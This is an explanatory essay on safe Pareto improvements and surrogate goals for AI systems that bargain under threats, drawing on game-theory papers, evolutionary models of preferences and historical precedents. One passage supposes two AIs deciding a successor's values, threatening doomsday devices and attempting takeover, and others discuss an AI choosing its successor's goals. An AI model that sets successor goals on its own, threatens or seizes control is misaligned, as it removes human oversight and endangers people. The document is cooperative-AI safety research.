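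### Promises that others can check afterwards

It is hard to prove what a delegate is trying to maximise, particularly if the delegate is a person or a committee. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching the players' actions. Courts or fear of a bad reputation could enforce these promises, and the players can keep their own goals.

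Players can, for instance, promise not to use certain actions. Deciding whether any set of such promises would produce an SPI in a given game is again NP-complete. Checking one set is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Computer scientists believe this problem also has no fast general method, but is easier than the NP-complete ones. If all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can jointly promise to do something else whenever the result would have been wasteful. An SPI then exists whenever a wasteful outcome remains after deleting the dominated actions.

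Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study token games in which self-interested players play for themselves. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. If both claim it by diplomatic announcement, each gets 2. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the one that sends its navy gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, each gets −10. Each country may expect to get the 5, but the most they can get between them is 7, so no fixed deal satisfies both.

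Instead, each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. They have promised to act on the result in a way that turns every original payoff v into 0.6v + 2. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2, and −10 becomes −4. The countries can achieve the −4 with an even chance of two announcements or two navies. (The paper's table gives −5.5 instead of −4, which doesn't fit its formula.) The countries get the higher payoffs partly by randomising over more ambitious claims that neither would make by default.

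*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets players promise to destroy some of their own payoff, to pay each other, or to sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token result. The paper applies payments to a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One driver also has a dominated option to concede, which would give the other driver 8. By using that option and sharing the 8, they can turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver then gets −2 in a crash, and a driver who swerves alone gets 3 while the other still gets 5.

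With outside buyers, SPIs exist in essentially every game in which the players' total payoff can vary. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that the new kinds of promise, especially payments, produced larger SPIs than earlier methods and did so substantially more often.

Token games can fail to reduce the harm from threats. To keep self-interested players behaving as before, each player's payoffs must all change by one formula of the form mv + b. In the business example, the competitor and the owner get (0, 0) if the competitor makes no threat and (80, −80) if the owner's agent gives in. Neither outcome can improve for one side without getting worse for the other, so an SPI must leave both unchanged. But a formula that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including the 300 of harm from a refused threat. Burning money or making payments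 between the two sides doesn't help, because both outcomes already have the highest possible total. A surrogate goal avoids the problem because the agent still treats a refused threat as a loss of 300 when it actually does the owner no harm.

Two further papers widen the framework. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider someone who chooses which game other people will play, such as the designer of a market. This person may have any preferences over the results and start from any list of outcome correspondences. Checking whether the list implies that one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so proving that no counterexample exists may take a very long time. The natural method is to chain correspondences. If game A corresponds to B and B to C, then A corresponds to C. This method can miss valid improvements,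 but it finds all of them under a technical condition that most natural assumptions satisfy. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), extend the definition of an SPI to any change in the players' strategies that is certain to leave everyone at least as well off.

### The justification gap

An SPI is certain to be at least as good as the default instructions, but one of the many other instructions a principal could give might be better still. We can call this the justification gap.

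The first robot owner, for example, could commit her robot to work on Project 2 without stealing. If the second owner's robot makes its best reply, it works on Project 2 and allows free access, and the first owner gets 5. With the SPI, she gets 5 only if both robots would have chosen Project 2 anyway, and 2 or 3 otherwise. Similarly, a business owner whose competitors always make their best reply should have his agent refuse every threat, because they would then make no threats.

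In the journal version of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other side may not make its best reply. They point to the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In theory the second player should accept almost any offer, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split. People who resent unfairness, or who want a reputation for resisting coercion, may punish a commitment that leaves them worse off. The second robot owner would have reason to punish the commitment to Project 2, because it gives him 3 when he might have got 4 by default. The SPI gives him no such reason. This is a good argument for choosing the SPI over a more selfish commitment, but it depends on how other people react.

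Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can use any SPI in an equilibrium of a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the others' programs. The default must give each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. But Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that program games have a great many equilibria. In the Demand Game, each country can secure 0, so there is also an equilibrium in which Aliceland takes the whole desert and the payoffs are (2, 0). Players therefore have no particular reason to choose an SPI just because they can use it in equilibrium.

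The gap would close if the principal already knew that the default was its best ordinary instruction, because an SPI on that instruction would be at least as good as every ordinary alternative. Trust in the delegate gives some support for this, since a parliament that trusts its commission's judgement would normally let it decide. But the other side's response to an SPI can change which instruction is best. Once competitors burn money instead of buying advertising, refusals no longer hurt the business owner, so he would prefer a tougher agent than the one he started with. DiGiovanni makes the related point that the parties may not all want to take part in an SPI, even if it would leave each of them better off than its original strategy would.

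### An agent that works this out alone

The theorems reduce what an AI system would have to know to adopt a surrogate goal. It wouldn't need to estimate how often its successor will refuse threats or solve the NP-complete search problem. If it expects one particular kind of threat, it already knows which outcome it wants to replace, and it only has to find a harmless substitute that is about as bad for the threatener.

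The AI would still have to be confident that the outcome correspondence holds. It can do its part by building a successor that responds to surrogate threats exactly as it would have responded to default ones. The rest depends on the threatener, who has to notice the change, believe it, and treat the two kinds of threat alike.

An agent acting alone is also limited to unilateral SPIs. It can adopt a surrogate goal, but it can't use the solution to the Demand Game unless the other side independently gives matching instructions. If it disarmed without them, its payoff would be −5.

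Because of the justification gap, two equally capable agents could both understand the theorems and choose differently. An agent that is sure others will respond optimally to its commitments will see more advantage in refusing every threat. An agent has a stronger reason to adopt the surrogate goal if it expects retaliation, or expects some threateners to commit before checking what it has committed to.

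These results apply to an agent that chooses its successor's goals by reasoning about them. A system that gets its behaviour from training may never make that choice. It may also violate the isomorphism assumption, because it could have learned to respond to advertising threats without ever encountering a threat to burn money.

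## Whether both sides would accept a surrogate goal

An SPI leaves every party at least as well off as its original strategy would, but a party may still have reason to reject it. Each party must decide whether to join before it knows how the others will bargain, and its decision may change how they bargain. This problem is separate from the justification gap, which is about whether another instruction would be better than the SPI.

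DiGiovanni's agenda describes two AIs negotiating over which values to build into a successor. A will demand a 50% share no matter what. B will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if A refuses. A refuses, so B sets off the device. Under an SPI, both would make the same demands as before, but if A refused, each would try to take over without using doomsday devices. Neither side loses bargaining power, and both avoid the worst outcome.

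A might still decline, for three reasons. B could join and then demand 90%, because a clash is now less dangerous. B could also stay out, keep its device, and demand 90% because it knows that A is willing to make conflicts less harmful. Finally, both could want an SPI but insist on different ones, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes two countries that would both prefer a lottery for a disputed territory to a war. One wants the odds to match its chance of winning the war, the other wants even odds, and they fight if neither gives way.

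A can deal with the first risk by joining only if B doesn't raise its demand. This doesn't help if B stays out, so A also needs reason to believe that outsiders won't treat it more harshly for joining.

Surrogate goals raise similar worries, even though only the target changes its goals. If a competitor switches to burning money, the business owner may also have made his agent tougher, and the owner risks facing larger demands. They also disagree about which surrogate to use, because the competitor would like one that she can threaten with few resources.

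### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé look for conditions under which each side would choose an SPI for its own reasons. Without seeing the other's program, each player submits the one it expects to do best given its beliefs about the other player. These beliefs may be wrong, so the players can fail to coordinate even though their programs can read each other's code.

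For example, two people each send an AI assistant to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person may suspect that the other's assistant asks for its owner's favourite slot but yields to any assistant that always insists on its own. The best reply to such an assistant is one that always insists. If both people reason this way, one assistant insists on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, so there is no meeting.

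A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, its default, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with ones that are at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up what each program's rule would put in place of that outcome.
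4. If the two replacements match, it plays its part in the new outcome. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

If both rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3, each person gets 1 instead of 0.

A player can turn any program it was going to submit into such a program by making the original the default. If the two sides agree on a replacement, the player does at least as well as before. If they don't, its program acts as the original would have, so the player loses nothing as long as the other program treats it as it would have treated the original. The proof therefore needs a no-punishment assumption, which is that each player is certain that no program it might face will treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

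This argument doesn't solve the selection problem, because the replacements still have to match exactly.

### The guarantee

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé address this by having each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in it is better for both players. If they don't overlap, the programs fall back on their defaults.

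In the meeting example, suppose the first person accepts any outcome that gives the second person at most 1, which is what the second would get by agreeing to slot 1. The second person likewise accepts any outcome that gives the first at most 1. Their sets of acceptable outcomes then overlap in those that give neither person more than 1, and the best of these is slot 3. Neither had to guess exactly what the other would propose. The first person could also still have got slot 1 if the second had accepted it.

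Under the paper's assumptions, the general result guarantees each player a minimum payoff if both are willing to renegotiate up to that point. This minimum is the least the player could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In a bargaining problem, it is roughly what the player would get by conceding everything. Under the same assumptions, no player expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate this far.

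Offering the other side only what it could have had by conceding doesn't encourage it to hold out. A more generous offer might lead it to refuse any other outcome, and the player who made the offer would then lose its chance of something better.

A player also can't always add the minimum to its set, because against some programs the rule might then pick the minimum instead of something better for that player. Each program therefore checks how the other chooses its set before choosing its own. The players must also agree on the rule for picking outcomes, but they have no reason to disagree about it, because they can get the same results under a different rule by announcing different sets.

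The full version of the Center's post applies the result to two countries dividing a territory worth 100. If they fail to agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50. A country that concedes everything gets 0. The guarantee therefore replaces each country's loss of 50 with a payoff of 0, but it doesn't ensure that they share the 100.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that their assumptions alone don't guarantee the players appreciably more than this minimum. Even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds and improve the outcome in every round, the players may end up barely above the minimum. Each player may expect the other to give way almost completely in the last round, and so make only tiny concessions before then.

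In the business example, the efficient outcomes are that the competitor makes no threat or that the owner's agent gives in. The competitor's minimum payoff is therefore 0 and the owner's is −80. A refused surrogate threat leaves her with −100 and him with 0, which is below her minimum and above his. The theorem doesn't show that she would accept this, because it covers players who both submit renegotiation programs. The paper lists unilateral SPIs, which include surrogate goals, as an open question. A commenter on the post predicts that a similar argument with different assumptions would cover surrogate goals, but doesn't give the argument.

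### What happens when an assumption fails

The no-punishment assumption has turned out to be the weakest part of the argument. According to the *Update for readers*, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the case for it is "pretty questionable", given that the published program offers the minimum to any opponent that uses the same general kind of program, however aggressively that opponent renegotiates.

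Suppose the second person in the meeting example would have accepted a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each on average. If the first person's program offers slot 3 in any case, the second can reject the coin toss and hold out for slot 2. If this fails, the second person still gets 1 from slot 3, whereas before there would have been no meeting. Holding out is therefore less risky for the second person, and the first may end up with 1 instead of an average of 2.

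The proposed fix is to offer the minimum only to programs that don't bargain harder because of the offer. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but says someone needs to confirm it formally. Until someone does, there is less reason to believe that real agents would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, though the theorem still follows from them.

The fix may not work on agents that know each other only in broad outline. DiGiovanni credits James Faville and Finnveden with the worry that an agent might avoid detailed information about others because acting on it would make the agent exploitable. It might check only whether the other side uses SPIs, and demand more from anyone who does. Making the offer conditional can't deter such an agent, because it never sees the condition.

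The result also assumes that the players commit independently. If one goes first, it may try to influence the other's choice, and its willingness to renegotiate may reveal private information, such as how much it fears a conflict. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without this assumption, though he says this needs to be checked more precisely.

Finally, the programs can verify what their opponents would have done in situations that never arose. In the doomsday example, A needs to know that B would have demanded 80% even if A had stayed out. If A can't check this, it can't rule out that B raised its demand because A joined. Surrogate goals might require less verification. If an AI has a surrogate goal and its owner leaves all the bargaining to it, other agents might only have to check what its goals are and that it is in charge. DiGiovanni's agenda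 lists this as something to investigate.

### Demands chosen with the SPI in mind

An SPI can leave a party's demand unchanged after it is made, but expecting the SPI can influence which demand the party chooses. A party that expects conflict to do little harm may demand more from the start, much as a driver with good insurance may take less care. Other parties may therefore refuse to join unless they know that the SPI didn't raise the demands they face.

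DiGiovanni's agenda proposes two ways to make this precise. An agent satisfies participation independence if it demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it demands what it would have demanded if it had known, before choosing its demand, that the other side would not join.

An agent can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. In DiGiovanni's example, the agent demands 60% whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would stay out. To see how, suppose the other side always accepts a demand for 50 out of 100, and accepts a demand for 60 with 90% probability. A refusal leads to a conflict in which the agent loses 100, or nothing if both sides use the SPI.

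If the agent knows that the other side won't join, it would get 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44 on average by demanding 60, so it demands 50. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the other side will join, the expected loss from a conflict falls to 20. It would then get 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 20 = 52 on average by demanding 60, so it commits to 60. It makes this demand of everyone, which satisfies participation independence. But an opponent who stays out faces a 10% chance of a full conflict, whereas without the SPI the two would have split the pie peacefully.

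Participation independence ensures that joining doesn't weaken anyone's bargaining position compared with refusing. It holds automatically in the program game, because the players choose without seeing each other's programs. DiGiovanni finds the case for requiring foreknowledge independence less clear, though he says some researchers consider it important. Foreknowledge independence would at least prevent an SPI from making conflict more likely with those who don't use it.

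Vojtech Kovarik raised the underlying objection in 2021, and DiGiovanni cites it in connection with foreknowledge independence. Kovarik argued that an SPI works fully as intended only if the parties otherwise act as if nobody had invented SPIs. In his example, a merchant sends a caravan through a forest where bandits ambush travellers. The SPI lets the bandits attack unarmed while the caravan treats them as armed.

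| Merchant's instruction to the caravan | Bandits attack armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan would normally give in, the SPI raises both payoffs from 3 to 4. But the merchant can change his instructions. The bandits do better with the SPI whatever he decides, and once they use it, he gets 9 by telling the caravan to resist, which leaves the bandits with −1 instead of 3. If they can visibly commit to attacking armed before he gives his instructions, they will do that instead of using the SPI.

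Kovarik also considered what happens when the other party can leave. The bandits could take up farming for a payoff of 1, which would suit the merchant. Kovarik then replaced the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters, leaving the other payoffs the same, and found that the rangers would leave and the merchant would close his route. The merchant would get 0 and the rangers 1, so both would have done better with the original outcome of 3 each.

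Such a change in policy may be very hard to detect. An owner could start to favour tougher agents without consciously deciding to, or tougher agents could become more common because they earn more. Kovarik added that in repeated dealings, a party might turn down a good SPI in the hope of a better offer next time.

Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer already knew their approach had this requirement, and that it wasn't so unrealistic. He suggested that two parties could each send a lawyer to negotiate and pay the lawyers in proportion to their payoffs under the SPI's modified rules. Even if the lawyers knew that the "war" they were trying to avoid was harmless, they would have a financial reason to treat it as real. If a client begged his lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would lose money by listening. Oesterheld acknowledged that a client might still hire a more aggressive lawyer because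 of the SPI. He also agreed that choosing an SPI can be as hard as the original bargaining, but said that in some games every SPI that leaves no room for further improvement removes most of the damage from the worst outcome.

The discussion of Kovarik's objection led to a distinction between two promises the caravan could make. The first is to respond to unarmed bandits as it responds to armed ones, which it could keep by resisting both every time. The second is to respond to both as it would have if all bandits were armed. Only the second promise protects the bandits, and Kovarik said he had no idea how anyone could make it in the setting he had in mind.

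Concession equivalence resembles the first promise. An agent that used to refuse 40% of threats could start refusing 70% of both kinds and still be concession-equivalent. The competitor in the business example therefore also needs some assurance that the owner didn't choose a tougher policy because he knew about the surrogate.

### Adopting the surrogate goal first

One way to provide this assurance is to adopt the surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain. Suppose the business owner sets his agent's policy himself, knowing that the agent will later adopt a surrogate goal. He loses nothing when the agent refuses a surrogate threat, so he has every reason to tell it to refuse them. If the agent instead sets the policy after adopting the surrogate goal, it counts a refused surrogate threat as a loss of 300, so it faces the same choice as it would with an ordinary advertising threat.

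This is why Oesterheld, in a passage DiGiovanni quotes, says that an agent should first adopt surrogate goals and "only then decide whether to make other commitments". DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only in this order. If so, an AI that commits early to a tough bargaining policy might prevent itself from using them later.

The order of commitments is easy to get right if an agent changes its goals immediately and bases all its later decisions on the new ones. It's harder when people plan far ahead. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who will hand his resources to an AI in 20 years and knows that he will use surrogate goals. In the meantime he makes many decisions, including how to train his AI systems, and these may make his AI more aggressive even though he never changes its bargaining policy directly.

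### Threateners with private costs

Even with a fixed policy, the target may not know a particular threatener's payoff from carrying out each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the consequences. If the target gives in, it loses R and the threatener gains R. If the threatener carries out a threat against the original goal, the target loses T and the threatener gets θₒ. If she carries out a surrogate threat, the target loses nothing and she gets θₛ. Only the threatener knows θₒ and θₛ, which are usually negative because carrying out a threat uses resources. They can also be positive, for example if she wants a reputation for following through.

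She chooses the surrogate threat whenever θₛ is greater than θₒ. If p is the probability that she carries out the threat, the surrogate goal saves the target

p · T · P(θₛ > θₒ)

on average, where P(θₛ > θₒ) is the probability that she finds the surrogate threat cheaper.

But when a threat becomes cheaper to carry out, the threatener is in a stronger position to make demands. Baumann estimates the effect with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for the deal two parties might reach given what each would get without one. It sets R at α(T − C)/2, where C is the cost of carrying out the threat and α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible it is. Each unit off the cost therefore raises the demand by α/2, and the target's expected bargaining loss is

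α · E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)] / 2

where E stands for the average over all threateners.

In the business example, T = 300 and p = 0.4, so setting α to 0.8 gives the earlier demand of 80 when C is 100. Suppose the cost of the advertising threat follows a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the cost of the surrogate threat varies independently with the same standard deviation around a lower average.

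| Average saving to the threatener from using the surrogate | Threats aimed at the surrogate | Harm avoided per threat | Bargaining loss per threat | Net benefit to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 |
| 20 | 76% | 91.2 | 9.6 | 81.6 |
| 40 | 92% | 110.6 | 16.4 | 94.2 |
| 60 | 98% | 118.0 | 24.1 | 93.9 |
| 80 | 99.8% | 119.7 | 32.0 | 87.7 |

If the target knew the threatener's exact costs, it could make the surrogate threat cost the threatener slightly less than the default threat and deflect every threat while giving up almost nothing. Without that knowledge, a surrogate with the same average cost as the default threat deflects only half of them. The net benefit is highest when the surrogate threat costs about 49 less, which deflects about 96%. To deflect the rest, the target would have to give up more in bargaining power than it would gain in avoided harm.

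Baumann concludes that, depending on T, p and α, adopting a surrogate goal might not be worthwhile however easy or hard the surrogate is to threaten, but that it could be if T is large. With bell curves like these, some level of difficulty always makes it slightly helpful, because a target can choose a surrogate that only a few threateners would find easier to threaten than the original goal, and only by a little. But this small benefit could easily be less than the trouble the new goal causes in ordinary life. The model also leaves out any increase in the number of threats, so it probably understates the harm of making the surrogate very easy to threaten.

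Threateners may also doubt that the surrogate goal is real. In his earlier post on implementation, Baumann points out that people usually infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. An agent that often takes trouble to avoid death clearly cares about survival. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect ordinary behaviour, so it leaves no such evidence. The agent could spend resources pursuing the surrogate to prove that it cares, though this would be wasteful. Baumann hopes developers can avoid the problem by making AI systems' goals transparent to others.

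DiGiovanni's full definition of concession equivalence includes a cost ratio, which can allow for both uncertain costs and doubts about the goal. The target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat whose cost to the threatener is higher by that ratio. A ratio barely above one is enough if the threatener's costs are known and she fully trusts the target. The ratio must be higher to compensate a threatener who has doubts, as in the earlier example.

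At a ratio of 1.67, for instance, the owner's agent treats a threat to burn $60 like a threat to spend $100 on advertising. The competitor then prefers the surrogate threat if she is at least 81% sure that the agent won't ignore it. As before, the drawback is that threateners without such doubts have a reason to make more threats.

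## What selection by payoff does to goals, in models and in history

In the cases so far, someone has deliberately chosen the surrogate goal. But many processes shape agents without anyone making that choice. Profitable firms survive, organisms with more offspring spread their traits, and training keeps the behaviour that scored best. Economists have found that when agents can see one another's goals, such processes often produce agents whose goals differ from what the process rewards.

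### Owners who pay for sales instead of profit

Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a player can gain by committing itself, and economists later applied the idea to the goals that a principal gives its delegate. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two competing firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner pays a manager according to a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers, who know each other's contracts, then decide how much to produce. A manager paid partly for sales gives less weight to production costs and so produces more. The rival manager expects this to push the price down and so produces less.

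Suppose each unit costs 10 to make and sells for 40 minus the two firms' total output. Their equations then give these results:

| Contracts | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximise profit | 10 and 10 | 20 | 100 and 100 |
| Firm 1 puts 75% of the weight on sales | 15 and 7.5 | 17.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 |
| Both put 60% of the weight on sales | 12 and 12 | 16 | 72 and 72 |

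The first owner makes more profit by hiring a manager who doesn't try to maximise it, because the contract changes what the rival does. Alice benefits from her fear of the platinum sphere for the same reason. But the owner's gain comes at the rival's expense, so the rival has a reason to hire the same kind of manager. Once both owners have chosen their best contracts, both earn less than if both managers had simply maximised profit.

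The gain also depends on the rival knowing about the contract. If only firm 1 rewards sales and its rival doesn't know, the rival still produces 10. Firm 1's manager then produces 13.75, and the firm's profit falls to about 86. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners would want their contracts known, and that managers would presumably learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings anyway.

The best goal for a manager varies with the type of competition. If the firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, each owner does better with a contract that discourages sales. Both managers then charge more, and both firms make more profit at their customers' expense. When many firms compete on quantity, the best contract is close to one that rewards profit alone. A monopolist's best contract also rewards profit alone, because there are no rivals to influence.

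An owner also can't influence a rival manager who has orders to produce a fixed quantity. Similarly, if a threatener commits to a default threat without looking at its target, the target can't change the threat by changing its own goals.

### Preferences that evolve

In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners deliberately choose their managers' goals. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari removed this deliberate choice in 1992 with what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach. Individuals inherit preferences and act on them, but their material payoffs determine how many offspring they have, including cultural offspring, as when people copy someone successful. Güth and Yaari studied a simple game between two players who knew each other's preferences. They found that a preference for reciprocity could be evolutionarily stable, meaning, roughly, that once nearly everyone has it, a few newcomers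 with different preferences do worse.

Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example with numbers. Two people fish in the same lake, and each one's effort leaves less for the other. With efforts x and y, the first person's payoff is

(10 − y/2)x − x²

If both maximise their own payoff, each chooses an effort of 4 and gets 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, and maximises her own payoff minus half of the other's, she fishes harder, with an effort of about 4.52. The other person sees that she is spiteful and cuts back to about 3.87. She gets 16.02, slightly more than if she had cared only about her own payoff, and the other gets 14.98.

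A few spiteful people can therefore begin to spread in a population of payoff-maximisers. They can't take it over, because two spiteful people who meet get only 14.81 each. On these figures, spiteful people lose their advantage when they make up about 13% of the population.

Alger reports that Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved a similar result for a very wide class of games. If people can see each other's preferences, a different preference can invade a population of payoff-maximisers. The successful preference need not be pleasant, as the lake example shows.

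### When others cannot see the preferences

If the spiteful fisher's preferences are hidden and spite is rare, the other person assumes that she is ordinary and chooses an effort of 4. Given her preferences, her best effort is then 4.5, which earns her 15.75. An ordinary fisher would have earned 16, so selection now works against spite.

More generally, Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude in their survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, that evolution favours pure material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If people can see each other's preferences, self-interest is unstable in virtually all games. If preferences are private but people with rare preferences meet each other unusually often, evolution favours people who give some weight to what would happen if others acted as they do.

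Self-interest also wins when a person's payoff depends only on his own actions, since there is then nobody to influence.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied cases in which players' preferences are neither fully visible nor completely private. They found that a strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who changed strategy alone would do worse, can become unstable if players even very rarely receive a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this depends on the quality of the signal. If players learn almost nothing from the signal, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often they receive it. For AI systems, this suggests that occasional thorough inspections might do more to change which goals survive than constant vague hints would.

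Most of these results cover only whether a few newcomers with different preferences would do better in a population where nearly everyone has the same preferences, so they don't show whether a goal that would survive once it was common would ever become common.

The models also usually allow selection only among preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that this is artificial, because evolution could also produce individuals that simply commit to an action. The paper recovers the older predictions by assuming that complicated strategies are penalised. A single preference may then be penalised less than a collection of separate rules for different situations. A fixed rule for answering money-burning threats could protect a business as well as a surrogate goal would. Selection might favour the goal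 only if the agent faced enough different threats to make separate rules cumbersome.

### What the models imply for surrogate goals

None of these models deals with surrogate goals, so applying them to threats is an inference. The running example gives some idea of what would happen if some agents had a working surrogate goal and the others were ordinary agents that refused every surrogate threat. The threatener would lose 95 by carrying out the surrogate threat and 100 by carrying out the default threat.

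| Average loss per threat to the original goal | Agent with the surrogate goal | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threateners can see each agent's goals | 48 | 168 |
| Goals are hidden, and up to 98% have the surrogate goal | 168 | 168 |
| Goals are hidden, and more than 98% have it | 48 | 0 |

The 98% comes from the threatener's calculation. If a share s of agents has the surrogate goal, a surrogate threat against a random agent succeeds 0.6s of the time and earns the threatener

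0.6s × 80 − (1 − 0.6s) × 95 = 105s − 95

on average. A default threat earns 8 whichever kind of agent it meets, so surrogate threats pay better only if s is above 103/105.

When threateners can see goals, the surrogate goal has a large advantage and should spread. When they can't, agents with the goal gain nothing from it while they are rare, and any trouble it causes in ordinary life puts them at a disadvantage. Even if nearly everyone had the goal, agents without it would do better, because they would benefit from threateners' switch to harmless threats without ever giving in to one. Their numbers would grow until threateners went back to default threats.

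The signs that an agent has a surrogate goal also have to be hard to fake. An agent that shows these signs but doesn't give in to surrogate threats would lose nothing, so selection would favour it until threateners stopped believing the signs.

The models usually assume that threateners can see a target's goals, but inspecting a target may take resources. In this example, finding a target with the surrogate goal raises the threatener's average profit from 8 to 10. If only 1% of targets have the goal, inspecting all of them is worth just 0.02 per threat. Threateners have little reason to look while surrogate goals are rare, and agents have no reason to adopt one until threateners look. Selection might never start, even though the goal could save targets 120 per threat. It would be more likely to start if inspection took few resources or if a designer gave the goal to many agents at once.

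If every threatener checked its target before committing to a threat, selection would favour agents that visibly refuse all threats over agents with visible surrogate goals.

Training an AI system may resemble this kind of selection only loosely. If training adjusts one agent against threateners that never change their behaviour, nothing rewards the agent for having a goal that would influence them. An outer learning loop that chose the agent's rewards would be more like the owners in Fershtman and Judd's model, because it could compare how rivals respond to different goals.

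### Single combat, counting coup and burnt flags

People have sometimes substituted less harmful acts for worse ones without any theory of surrogate goals. DiGiovanni lists single combat and counting coup as historical precedents for SPIs but warns of "important disanalogies", and credits Jesse Clifton and Carl Shulman with the examples. Baumann's example of flag burning may be a third precedent.

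In single combat, two champions fight in place of their armies, and both sides agree to accept the result. This resembles simulated conflict, an SPI in which AI systems make their usual demands but settle any clash by honouring the result of a simulated war. The best-known stories are poor evidence that such agreements worked. In the Bible, Goliath proposes that the loser's people will serve the winner's, but when David kills him, the Philistines flee and the Israelites pursue them. In the *Iliad*, the Greeks and Trojans swear oaths before Paris and Menelaus duel over Helen, and a Trojan archer soon breaks the truce. These are scripture and epic poetry, so they are better evidence of how people imagined such agreements than of how often armies kept them.

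Both stories show why the substitute is hard to enforce: the losing side still has its army, so only oaths, reputation or fear of the gods can hold it to the bargain. AI systems might bind themselves more firmly, for example by handing control to a program that will honour the result. But they would still have to agree on the contest, and a side with the stronger army and the weaker champion has good reason to refuse a duel. This is the SPI selection problem again. A surrogate goal avoids that negotiation because only the target changes its goals, though the threatener still has to go along with the change.

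Counting coup was a practice among peoples of the North American Plains, including the Crow, Cheyenne and Lakota. A warrior could win honour by touching an enemy in battle and getting away, so a brave but fairly harmless act could earn some of the prestige that might otherwise have come from killing. The warrior's own community made the substitute binding by deciding which deeds deserved honour, so the enemy didn't have to agree to it.

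The historical record of counting coup is much better than that of the famous duels, since it includes testimony and drawings by people who took part. But outsiders wrote down much of it, often after the fighting had ended, and customs varied between peoples. Plains warfare also involved killing, so we can't tell how many deaths the practice prevented. It differs importantly from a surrogate goal because the attacker was the one who valued the harmless act. Counting coup is more like a competitor earning her reputation by burning money instead of by ruining businesses. It also didn't require a demand that the other side could accept or refuse.

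With flag burning, the target does value the substitute. People's anger is credible because they plainly feel it, and some will take risks to act on it. There is plenty of evidence of such reactions, but much less reason to think they deflect worse attacks. Many people who burn a flag want to insult or protest, and might have no other way to harm the country.

A flag is also a poor surrogate by Baumann's conditions. People care about it because it stands for the country, so the two goals are closely related, and an attack on the flag can look like the start of an attack on the country. Angry responses to burnt flags or holy books can also lead to violence, and then the surrogate is no longer harmless. An AI designer could choose something with no such associations. Baumann thought a society might do the same if everyone agreed to teach the next generation a somewhat arbitrary goal.

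## Reinforcement learning agents that face threats

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda, which Jesse Clifton wrote, illustrates surrogate goals with a small game. A threatener demands something worth 5 to each side. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out a default threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. If the threatener carries out a surrogate threat instead, it loses 1.9 and the target loses nothing. The target sends a representative to deal with the threatener, and the representative counts a carried-out surrogate threat as a loss of 10. The threatener then does at least as well with the surrogate threat, whatever the representative decides, so it has no reason to threaten anything the target values.

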